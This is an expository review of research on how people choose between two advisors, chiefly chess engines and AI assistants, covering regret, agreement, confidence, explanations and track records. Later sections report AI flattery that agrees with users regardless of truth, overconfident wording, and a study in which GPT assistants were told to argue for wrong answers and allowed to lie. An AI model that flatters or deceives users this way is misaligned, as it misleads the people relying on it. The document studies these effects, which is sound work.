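Althöfer's experiments come closest to running this test with a real person. In his setup, called Dreihirn or 3-Hirn ("three brains"), two computers each proposed a move, and the human could choose only between them. If both proposed the same move, the human had to play it. Althöfer's own rating was about 1900 to 1950. Whittington, in *AEGON NEWS*, lists the results up to 1995 as follows.

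| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Games | Rating achieved by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 20 | 1720 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 20 | 2100 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 8 | 2250 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 25 | 2500 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | 6 | 2400 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | 6 | 2550 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 8 | 2525 |

The team did better than the stronger program in every row, by 75 to 300 points. Whittington puts the typical gain at 200 to 300 points, and Althöfer (2015), in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, puts it at 200.

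These gains don't test the prediction directly. The prediction compares a player's rating with two engines to the same player's rating with each engine alone, whereas the list gives the programs' own ratings. Althöfer might also have done better than a single program if he had been helped by that program alone.

Each row is also uncertain on its own. The 1985 team's 7 wins and 13 losses give a standard error of about 80 rating points, and an eight-game match gives about 100. Seven consecutive gains are unlikely to be luck, although they could partly reflect programs that were underrated against human opponents.

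Althöfer also knew which computer had proposed each move, so the test was not blind. The experiment was meant to have the computers handle tactics while the human judged long-term plans, which programs of that time handled badly, so a club player could see something the advisors missed. That was probably less true by 1995, when the programs were about 500 points stronger than Althöfer and the gain over the better program was the smallest in the list. The smaller gain fits the prediction about advisors far above the player's level, but one match of eight games, with no result for Althöfer working with a single program, is very little evidence for it.

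Althöfer also suggested that someone undecided between two chess computers could play a game in this way and see whose moves they liked more on average. This resembles the running example, but it measures which computer the buyer likes, and a buyer may simply like the one that agrees with them.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a team of two nearly equal engines, and a program did learn from the results of games to choose between them. But its experience was far more informative than a person's. Whenever the engines disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game to the end from both recommended moves, so the program could learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A human player sees only the game that follows the chosen move.

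For this pair of engines, a player probably could not have replaced that experience with a simple rule such as "follow the left engine in endgames." Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where the program chose one engine with those where it chose the other, using features such as the number of pieces left and how freely the king could move. Every feature differed only slightly between the two groups. When they trained a simpler program that could only add up such features with fixed weights, it chose the same engine every time.

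### Judging advisors by their moves

Results accumulate slowly, so people may be tempted to judge each engine by the quality of its moves. Researchers who try to detect cheating in chess face a similar problem, because they have to tell from a player's moves whether the player had help from an engine.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated honest and assisted games of 40 moves and measured how well a statistical test could tell them apart. The test's score was the chance that it would rate a random assisted game as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. For a single game, the test scored 0.53 when the help was subtle and 0.71 when it was blatant. Over matches of up to 60 games, it detected blatant help 98% of the time and subtle help less than 1% of the time.

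In another simulation, the cheater used the engine only after the hardest positions. Over 40 games, the test had almost no chance of detecting five or fewer assisted moves per game, but it detected 12 per game 79% of the time. If this kind of test can't detect five unusually good moves per game over dozens of games, one unusually bad move every other game should be at least as hard to detect. This is an inference from cheating to advice, however, and a blunder usually stands out more than a good move.

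Averages can also miss a difference completely. Turk and Polson rearranged the moves in simulated honest games so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions. The average loss per move stayed at 4.27 centipawns, and the share of moves matching an engine's first choice at 47.2%. A test based on these averages scored exactly 0.5, while one that took account of the order scored 0.75. The simulation favored the second test because only the order differed, but it shows that two advisors can have identical averages when one is strong in hard positions and the other in easy ones. The first would be more useful to a player who can manage the easy positions alone.

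Comparing advisors by move quality also requires a way to grade their moves. Turk and Polson used a reference engine, but a player who can consult an engine strong enough to grade both advisors has little need of either. The exception is a player who can check the moves only after the game, as is usual in competitive chess.

### Does a small gap matter?

Two advisors this hard to tell apart must be almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one the player follows for a single move. Over many decisions, how much it matters depends on how long the player takes to learn which advisor is better and how much each wrong choice hurts the player's results in the meantime.

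Mathematicians study this as the two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. The *regret* is the total payoff lost compared with choosing the better option every time. If the averages differ by Δ, each wrong choice loses Δ on average, but learning which option is better takes a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ². Multiplying the two gives a regret of about 1/Δ, so a smaller gap leads to more regret as long as the player has time to learn.

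The total loss can't keep growing as the gap Δ shrinks to zero. A player with *T* games left who picks an engine at random and keeps it loses *T*Δ/2 on average compared with using the better engine throughout, and this approaches zero as Δ does. The total loss is therefore small for tiny gaps, rises to a peak as the gap widens, and then falls.

The simplest strategy that Garivier and colleagues analyze makes this easy to calculate. The player tries each engine for *n* games and then keeps the one with the better record. If σ is the standard deviation of a single game's score, the expected loss is approximately

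*n*Δ + (*T* − 2*n*) Δ Φ(−Δ√(*n*/2) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a point. The first term is the cost of the trial games with the worse engine. The second is the cost of keeping the wrong engine afterwards, multiplied by the chance of having picked it. The table uses *T* = 1,000 games, σ = 0.5 and the best value of *n* for each gap.

| Gap in score per game | Points lost with a random choice | Points lost with the best trial |
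|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 9 |

A player with 1,000 games left to play loses the most points when the gap between the two engines is about 0.10 points per game. If any blunder loses the game, this is the gap between A and an engine that blunders on 1.4% of moves. The worst gap is proportional to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of games left, so for someone with only 100 games left it is about 0.30. The gap between A and B, 0.22 points per game, is close to the worst for a player with a little under 200 games left.

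The objection holds for very small gaps. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives 2/√*T* as the gap below which choosing at random loses little, when σ is 1. With σ at 0.5 and 1,000 games, this gap is about 0.03 points. Below it, a careful trial saves at most a few points over all 1,000 games. The objection also partly holds for a careful player at the worst gap, who loses 16 points in 1,000 games.

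But the table assumes a player who keeps records, runs a trial of the right length and acts on the result. A player who settles on the worse engine at the start and never reconsiders loses 100 points at a gap of 0.10, six times the loss in the table. This loss grows in proportion to the number of games, while the careful player's worst possible loss grows only with the square root of that number. The table also assumes the player knows the size of the gap, which *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook on learning from repeated decisions, says makes the problem essentially trivial.

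Committing to one engine for good also leads to worse results. Garivier and colleagues prove that, over long periods, any strategy that first tests and then commits has about twice the regret of the best strategy that keeps adjusting its choices to new results. An engine that did well in the trial may disappoint later, and a player who has committed to it can't switch. Someone with two similar advisors should therefore occasionally recheck the one they rejected.

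### Learning when to follow which advisor

Telling the advisors apart is harder if neither is better in every kind of situation. To know when to follow B, a player has to compare them separately in each kind, with only part of the evidence for each comparison.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyze this for one AI and a person who makes yes-or-no decisions. The person has some level of confidence before seeing the advice, and the AI displays a confidence of its own. If there are *h* possible levels for the person and *k* for the AI, then for any way of learning there are problems in which the regret over *T* decisions is at least proportional to

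√(*h* × *k* × *T*).

In one dataset, people had 4 levels of confidence and the AI had 13. This makes 52 combinations, so the bound is about seven times as high as for a single combination. It holds even though the person learns the right answer after every decision, whatever they chose, which is more information than players usually get.

Learning is easier when the two kinds of confidence are *aligned*, meaning that higher confidence in "yes" from either the person or the AI never goes with a lower chance that "yes" is correct. The best policy is then to answer "yes" whenever the AI's confidence exceeds a cut-off that depends on the person's own confidence, so the person has to learn only one cut-off for each of their own confidence levels. The regret of a suitable algorithm grows in proportion to √(*h* × *T* × log *T*) and no longer depends on the number of confidence levels the AI displays.

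Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on records from two studies, in which 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game and 471 people did tasks such as dating paintings. Algorithms that relied on alignment learned with less regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though the alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task about people's incomes, where the chance of a "yes" did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

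These experiments involved one AI advisor and measured how hard the problem is for an algorithm, not how well people learn. A player using two chess engines that each display an evaluation has at least as many combinations to learn about. When there are only a few games to learn from, treating one engine as better in every situation is a reasonable shortcut, even if it is slightly wrong.

### When one error is irreversible

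All of this theory assumes that the player survives their mistakes and can use what they learned in the next game. If the first serious error prevents any further games, learning by trial and error largely fails.

Suppose the player picks one of the two engines at random and follows it until its first blunder, which is final. Every faultless move is slight evidence that the engine is A, because A gets 99% of moves right and B 98%. After 69 faultless moves, the odds that it is A have only doubled. Reaching 95% confidence takes 290 faultless moves, and even a player who has picked A has only a 5% chance of getting that far. A blunder is much stronger evidence than a faultless move, but it comes too late to be useful.

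Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this kind of problem in general. They point out that most learning algorithms essentially try every option and see what works. Their usual goal is to make the average loss per decision approach zero, which still allows any number of costly mistakes in total. Plaut and colleagues instead let μ*ₜ* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet. The aim is to keep the product

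μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ*_T*

close to what a mentor would achieve. The learner can ask the mentor what to do, but never sees the chances themselves.

In the worst case, a learner provably either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, there is an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of asking both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to act alone in situations similar to those the learner has already asked about and to ask for help in unfamiliar ones.

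The player can't use either of two unlabeled engines as that mentor, because they don't yet know which one to follow. They need another source of correct answers, such as endgame positions that tablebases have already solved, where a wrong recommendation reveals the weaker engine without the player losing a game.

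## Agreement, confidence and explanations as substitutes for accuracy

A player with two unlabeled engines and no outside source of correct answers rarely finds out which of two conflicting moves was right, but still forms an opinion of the engines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, includes the principle that people infer trust in AI. They can infer it from whether the advisor agrees with them, how sure it sounds, how quickly it answers and how well it explains its advice. These cues all correlate with accuracy under some conditions but favor the worse advisor under others.

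### Why agreement is a reasonable signal

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person picks the right one with probability *a*, an advisor picks it with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The person can therefore use agreement to tell which advisor is better without learning any correct answers.

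Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use this formula to show that a person who relies on agreement underrates good advisors. Even a perfect advisor would agree with the person here only 70% of the time. The difference between advisors also shrinks, here from 20 points of accuracy to 8 points of agreement, and it disappears if the person is only guessing.

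In the running example, the engines' disagreements are questions of this kind, with two moves to choose from. The player described earlier prefers the right move in 60% of disagreements. If that holds whichever engine is right, the player sides with A 53% of the time and with B 47%. By the statistical standards used above, the player would need about 1,700 disagreements, or 1,450 games, to detect that A agrees with them more often. A player who learns which engine was right each time needs about 57 games to detect that A is right more often.

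People can learn how accurate an advisor is faster if they consider how sure they were of their own answers. If a person is 80% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. If the person was only guessing, the disagreement is almost no evidence of how good the advisor is. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people weight agreement by their own confidence in this way. A person can then discover that an advisor is more accurate than they are, because a good advisor agrees with them most consistently on the questions they are sure about.

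### What happens when errors are shared

Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas in three experiments. Participants briefly saw two boxes, decided which held more dots, and said how sure they were. They then heard the opinion of a virtual advisor, presented as a photograph and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The advisors were meant to seem human, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

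In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants' own. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The more accurate advisors influenced participants more, even without feedback. Participants who got no feedback also tended to rate these advisors as more trustworthy, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

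The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on 60% of questions, because it often disagreed when the participant was wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed on 80% of questions, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the participant. This second advisor agreed with 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was very slight evidence that the participant was wrong.

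Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no effect on the ratings. More accurate advisors did influence participants' final answers somewhat more, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most, but participants still preferred advisors who agreed with them. The accuracy gap in this experiment was 20 points. If people overlook a gap that large, a small difference in agreement could easily decide which of two nearly equally accurate advisors they trust.

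In the third experiment, all three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of questions. They differed only in when they agreed.

| Participant's first answer | Bias-sharing advisor agrees | Unbiased advisor agrees | Anti-bias advisor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, low confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Right, medium confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right, high confidence | 80% | 70% | 60% |
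| Wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The anti-bias advisor is the most useful of the three because support helps most when people are right but unsure and may abandon a correct answer. Support helps little when they are already sure.

The 25 participants with feedback seem to have noticed this. They trusted the anti-bias advisor most and the bias-sharing advisor least, a statistically reliable difference. The 23 participants without feedback trusted the bias-sharing advisor most. Its lead over the unbiased advisor was statistically reliable, but its lead over the anti-bias advisor could have been chance.

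A model that learns from confidence-weighted agreement explains part of this pattern. Unlike a model that only counts agreements, it can distinguish the three advisors without feedback. But it ranked the anti-bias advisor last, while people who received no feedback gave the unbiased advisor the lowest average rating. The groups were small, so the exact order is weak evidence.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of people who advise each other. Half were biased towards one answer and half towards the other, but both halves were equally accurate. When feedback was rare or absent, the simulated people came to trust those who shared their bias more than those who did not. Frequent feedback removed most of this preference.

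### Does a weaker engine agree with the player more?

The same thing might happen with chess engines if the mistakes of the weaker engine, B, resemble the player's own. Suppose that when B errs, the player prefers B's wrong move 60% of the time, perhaps because it is a natural-looking capture with a hidden refutation. A's mistakes are rarer and less tempting, and the player prefers them 40% of the time. A is then right in 67% of disagreements, but the player sides with A in only 40% of them and so thinks B is the better engine.

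This conjecture is plausible for an engine like Maia, which learned to predict human moves and should therefore agree with people unusually often. Yet Maia scored slightly better than Leela in Shoresh and Loewenstein's games, so an engine that plays like a human is not always the worse advisor. An artificially weakened engine may also blunder in ways no human would, and so agree with the player less. The conjecture applies best to engines that are weaker because they overlook the same things as the player.

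Agreement is a better guide for strong players, who recognize more of B's mistakes and so agree with A more often. A weak player has to judge the engines with the same limited understanding of chess that made advice necessary.

### When the advisor contradicts a firm belief

Agreement affects trust in the advisor, but people also have to decide how to use each piece of advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, using AI recommendations. Participants were unfamiliar with the "data-generating process", the way the AI arrived at its recommendations. Each of the 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, an AI recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate.

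AI advice changed participants' estimates much more when it contradicted a firm belief than when it confirmed one. When participants already gave "over 21" a probability of at least 90% and the AI agreed, their average estimate moved by less than one percentage point. When the AI recommended "over 21" to participants who had put the probability at 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had leaned only slightly against "over 21" moved by about 8 points.

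So people do listen when an AI contradicts them, but a move to 31.8% still leaves the average participant on their original side of the question. The AI was right on 76% of the photographs and the participants' first estimates were right on 62%, so many participants would have done better to change sides. Similarly, a chess player who is nearly certain that a losing move is good might become less certain when one engine disagrees, but still play it. If the other engine recommends the move, the player has even less reason to reconsider.

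About half of the participants received information on the AI's accuracy, including its overall rate of 76%, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as those who received none. This suggests that labeling one engine "99%" and the other "98%" may not solve the problem. However, participants saw only one AI, and two numbers side by side might attract more attention.

Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs about the answer, so their results don't show whether contradiction made people trust the AI less. Contradiction could change people's beliefs about the answer and also lower their trust in the AI. A player might take an engine's warning seriously on one move but grow to like the engine less because it gives so many warnings.

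### Confidence

People also notice an advisor's confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people were more likely to ask for advice when the advisor expressed confidence or seemed confident, and less likely when they felt confident themselves.

An advisor's confidence is a sound guide if the advisor is right more often when it is sure. In the first of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, every advisor said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Two were always right when sure, while the other two were no more accurate when sure than when unsure. The first two influenced participants more, with or without feedback.

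Confidence that shows when advice is likely to be right can be more useful than higher overall accuracy. One advisor was right only 60% of the time, but it was always right when sure and right only 20% of the time when unsure. With two possible answers, someone who followed it when it was sure and did the opposite when it was unsure would be right 90% of the time. The other advisor was right 80% of the time, but its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, so someone relying on it could not be right more than 80% of the time.

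A chess player who distrusts one engine's move can't play its opposite, but they can play the other engine's move. Suppose B gave a warning before every blunder and at no other time. The player could take A's move after a warning and follow B otherwise. They would then blunder only when both engines erred, on 0.02% of moves, compared with 1% for a player who always follows A. No real engine predicts its own mistakes this well, but the example shows that a slightly weaker advisor could be better to follow if its warnings were accurate.

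People may respond to confident wording whether or not it indicates accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which people could not tell how reliable a language model's answers were. The researchers then reworded the answers to express low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure", and this strongly affected how much people trusted the answers. The wording was useful here because it reflected the model's internal confidence. A model that always wrote "I am sure" could presumably gain the same trust even if its answers were unreliable.

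A chess engine's evaluation doesn't show how likely the engine is to be right, though players can easily mistake it for confidence. A player who compares two engines' evaluations can even end up favoring the one that has made a mistake. Suppose engine A recommends a quiet move and evaluates it at +0.3, while engine B recommends a capture and evaluates it at +1.5 because its search missed the opponent's best reply. A player who picks the higher number will blunder. Engines often recommend bad moves because they overestimate them, so their evaluations tend to be too high when their advice is wrong.

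A player can avoid this trap by evaluating both moves with both engines. If A finds the reply that B missed, it will give the capture a low evaluation. The player still has to decide which engine to trust, but a large difference between the two evaluations of the same move at least suggests that the position needs more thought.

### Confidence that people read into a machine

People also attribute confidence to advisors that express none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Both agents' choices and response times came from the same human data, so they performed alike. Participants then rated how confident each had seemed, from 0 to 100.

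Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more competent and more trustworthy. The difference in perceived confidence persisted when a "computer algorithm" replaced the "robot" (57 against 48) and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (63 against 59). It disappeared when the task was to recognize emotions in faces, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be especially good at that.

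A further experiment with 52 people tested whether labelling advice as human or algorithmic affects how often people take it. Participants made their own choice and then saw the choice of either another person or an algorithm. They changed their answer in about 30% of the cases where the advice contradicted them. The odds of changing were roughly four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from another person, although the algorithm's advice was no more accurate.

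If both advisors are machines, this general preference for machines should benefit them equally. It may still matter if one seems more like a specialized chess program and the other more like a chatbot, but Colombatto and Fleming did not test such a pair.

Their last experiment compared two machines, so it is closer to the running example. The 57 participants first watched "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" make choices, with feedback after each one. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the second part, both were right 65% of the time and participants no longer got feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate in the first part as more confident (59 versus 55), more competent and more trustworthy.

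Some of this is reasonable, because an algorithm with a much better record over dozens of choices probably is better, and the participants could not have known that the researchers had changed it. But people may count the same evidence twice. They remember the good record, which makes each new answer seem more confident, and then treat that apparent confidence as another reason to trust the algorithm.

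When two advisors are close in accuracy, a good start is often luck. As calculated earlier, B has the better record after six games with each engine 14% of the time, even when any blunder loses. If the early record affects how the player judges later moves, B could keep an undeserved advantage for some time. In the experiment, though, the effect was only about 4 points on a 100-point scale after an accuracy gap of 25 points, so a smaller early lead would probably have a weaker effect.

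### Speed

Participants in the first of these experiments also thought that faster answers were more confident. This is a sensible way to judge people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. The participants judged the robot this way too, and response time affected their ratings of the robot even more than their ratings of the person.

A machine's speed usually depends on things other than its confidence, such as the hardware, the network or a time limit. Chess engines generally find better moves if they can search for longer. If two copies of one engine run on the same computer and one answers in a tenth of the time, the faster copy is almost certainly the weaker advisor, but a player who mistakes its speed for confidence will prefer it.

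People may not always prefer speed, however. ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* discusses a study in which a delay of about nine seconds may have made an AI seem more useful, and warns that users who equate waiting with quality could come to trust the AI too much. People making a perceptual choice may expect a quick answer, while people asking for analysis may expect a slower one. In either case, the delay is a poor guide to accuracy unless the person knows what caused it.

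### Explanations

An explanation seems a better basis for judgement because it gives the player something to check, but its value depends on whether it contains information about the move.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Participants recruited online practiced on up to ten puzzles about forks (attacking several pieces at once) and pins (immobilizing a piece). When they chose a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, a second got empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

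The score for each puzzle was higher for participants who needed fewer moves and less time.

| Explanation during practice | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test puzzles, participants who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones, but they did not appear to notice that the useful explanations were better. The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the agent, and the two groups with explanations did not differ in how much they thought the explanations had explained.

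Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to increase satisfaction, but the group without explanations was just as satisfied. The study therefore doesn't show that empty explanations make people more satisfied. It was also small, with about 30 survey answers per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Because the agent always recommended the right move, the study couldn't test whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong recommendation.

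That would require the explanation to be worse when the move is worse. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found little sign of this in language models. Models chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles, and Parfenova removed every direct mention of the chosen move from each explanation. A second model then tried to guess the move from the position and the edited explanation. It should often have succeeded if the explanations contained the real reasons for the moves.

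When GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, both wrote the explanations and guessed the move from them, it recovered its own chosen move in 38% to 40% of cases. The explanations pointed to the correct solution in only 6% to 9% of cases. When two other models did the guessing, they recovered the chosen move in less than 10% of cases. In a controlled comparison on 50 puzzles, the edited explanations gave no reliable improvement over the position alone. The original explanations helped a great deal, but mainly because they named the move.

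Explanations that used familiar chess vocabulary could also fit the chosen move well even when the move was wrong. In pawn endings, the chosen move could be recovered from 55% of the explanations that mentioned a typical theme, such as a passed pawn, and from 26% of those that did not. The share of correct moves hardly differed, at 14% and 11%. In rook endings, moves explained in such terms were correct slightly less often than the others.

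Irrelevant explanations also hurt performance. When Parfenova gave another model a position with a short explanation from a different puzzle, the share of puzzles in which the model ranked the correct move among its top three fell from 42% to 26%. Parfenova tested only models, and people might be better at noticing that an explanation doesn't fit the board. Newer models also play much better than the ones in this study, so their explanations would be right more often even if they were no more faithful.

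When two chess engines disagree, an explanation is more useful if it makes a claim the player can verify. Even a beginner can look at the board and see whether "This forks the king and rook" is true, whereas "This improves your position" fits almost any move. But verifying a claim may not reveal a blunder, which usually lies in something the explanation leaves out. For example, a move can fork the king and rook and also allow checkmate.

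### Flattery and shared reasons

An advisor flatters people when it agrees with them whether or not they are right. One advisor in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment behaved much like this. It was 60% accurate and agreed with participants 80% of the time, and participants who received no feedback trusted it more than an accurate advisor that disagreed more often.

A language model can flatter a chess player who asks "Isn't the knight sacrifice winning here?" instead of "What is the best move?", because the first question reveals which move the player prefers. A chess engine that receives only the position lacks that information. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models agreed with users' mistaken views and people favored responses that agreed with them. An advisor with hostile aims could use this tendency to win trust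 with little effort.

An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that people want more than agreement. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favored and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

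When asked which advisor they would want to consult, participants chose the third most often (40% of choices), followed by the one that shared both their decision and their reasons (31%) and the one that shared only their decision (29%). Perhaps people who ask for advice want to hear an alternative, as long as it accounts for what they care about.

This preference disappeared when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks. Choices shifted by 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons to the one that also shared their decision, and neither was then reliably preferred. The share of participants who preferred to use no advisor was 12% when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The new tasks also differed from the dilemmas in that participants had seen the advisors' replies to the dilemmas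 but did not see how they would handle the new tasks.

The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether shared reasons lead people to a less accurate advisor. The researchers also inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire and may have inferred some wrongly, so an advisor that seemed to contradict a participant may have agreed with them.

If the result carries over to chess, an advisor could be persuasive without endorsing the player's move. A player who wants to attack might reject a defensive move from A and accept a different attacking move from B, because B's explanation starts from the player's plan. B's advice would be good if the attack works, but if the position calls for defense, the player would make a mistake that A's move would have avoided.

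## Learning from an advisor's record, with and without feedback

An advisor's past record is better evidence of its accuracy than its confidence or explanations, but only for someone who knows which of its recommendations were right. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether assistants had been right in all, half or none of their earlier conversations, and what people learned about that record.

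### Five conversations with one assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics or probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the assistant might not always be correct.

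The first four conversations established the assistant's record. They covered questions the participant had felt sure about, two of which the participant had answered correctly and two incorrectly. Whatever its record, the assistant agreed with the participant on two of the four, so participants couldn't judge how good it was by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the assistant's answer.

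In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 had the same kind of conversations without feedback.

| Assistant's record | Switched in the fifth conversation, with feedback | Switched in the fifth conversation, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

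With feedback, the always-right and always-wrong assistants differed significantly in how persuasive they were. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

Each participant had felt especially unsure about their fifth question, which helps explain why so many switched. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, 61% is high for people who had just seen the assistant fail four times out of four. These participants relied on the assistant even though they distrusted it, rating their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

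### What the headline figures measure

The study's abstract reports that, with feedback, people trusted helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. All four figures come from the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, which had 420 participants. In this harder test, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

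Every switch in that conversation was therefore a mistake. The 67% who switched had been sure of a correct answer and gave it up after an assistant that had been right four times out of four argued against it. That record was a reasonable basis for some trust, but learning from it made people more likely to accept the assistant's first error. The 10-point difference without feedback could easily be chance.

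About half of the participants had no conversation. They saw a single line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons.

| Record and feedback | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but with both, the advisor's record mattered when people had feedback and made no reliable difference when they didn't. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may just learn how often a source is right, without forming a bond with it through conversation. This makes the results more relevant to chess engines, which show a move and an evaluation but don't argue for them.

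### Human advisors and true claims

Experiment 4 compared an assistant based on GPT-5 with human advisors who had the same instructions to persuade. All the decision-makers received feedback. Across the five conversations, their final answer matched the advisor's 83% of the time with the AI and 65% of the time with a human.

The AI was also the only advisor that clearly benefited from a good record. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to its answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the human advisors often explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with 5% for the AI.

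People relied heavily on the AI before it had any record. In the first conversation, 83% of those who disagreed with it changed their answer. After a perfect record, the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is mostly lost through visible errors. A chess player would presumably trust two good engines highly from the start, and would have little reason to trust one more than the other until they noticed a mistake.

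Jones and colleagues found that false advice was only slightly less persuasive than true advice, even though it is harder to defend. They pooled the first and last conversations in which an assistant's record could not be confused with the truth of its current claim. The AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage of truth was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. This advantage did not appear when the AI gave bare hints.

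Confidence is also an unreliable defense. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

In Experiment 2, participants rejected many false claims even without feedback. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, they came to agree with the always-right one 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53% of the time. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed both equally. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they didn't conclude that an advisor was bad after rejecting its claims.

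Participants were also poor at telling error from intent. In Experiment 1, those advised by the always-wrong assistant rated it almost as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). They had learned from feedback that the advice was bad but not why, which matters because an incompetent advisor and a hostile one call for different precautions.

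### From always wrong to slightly worse

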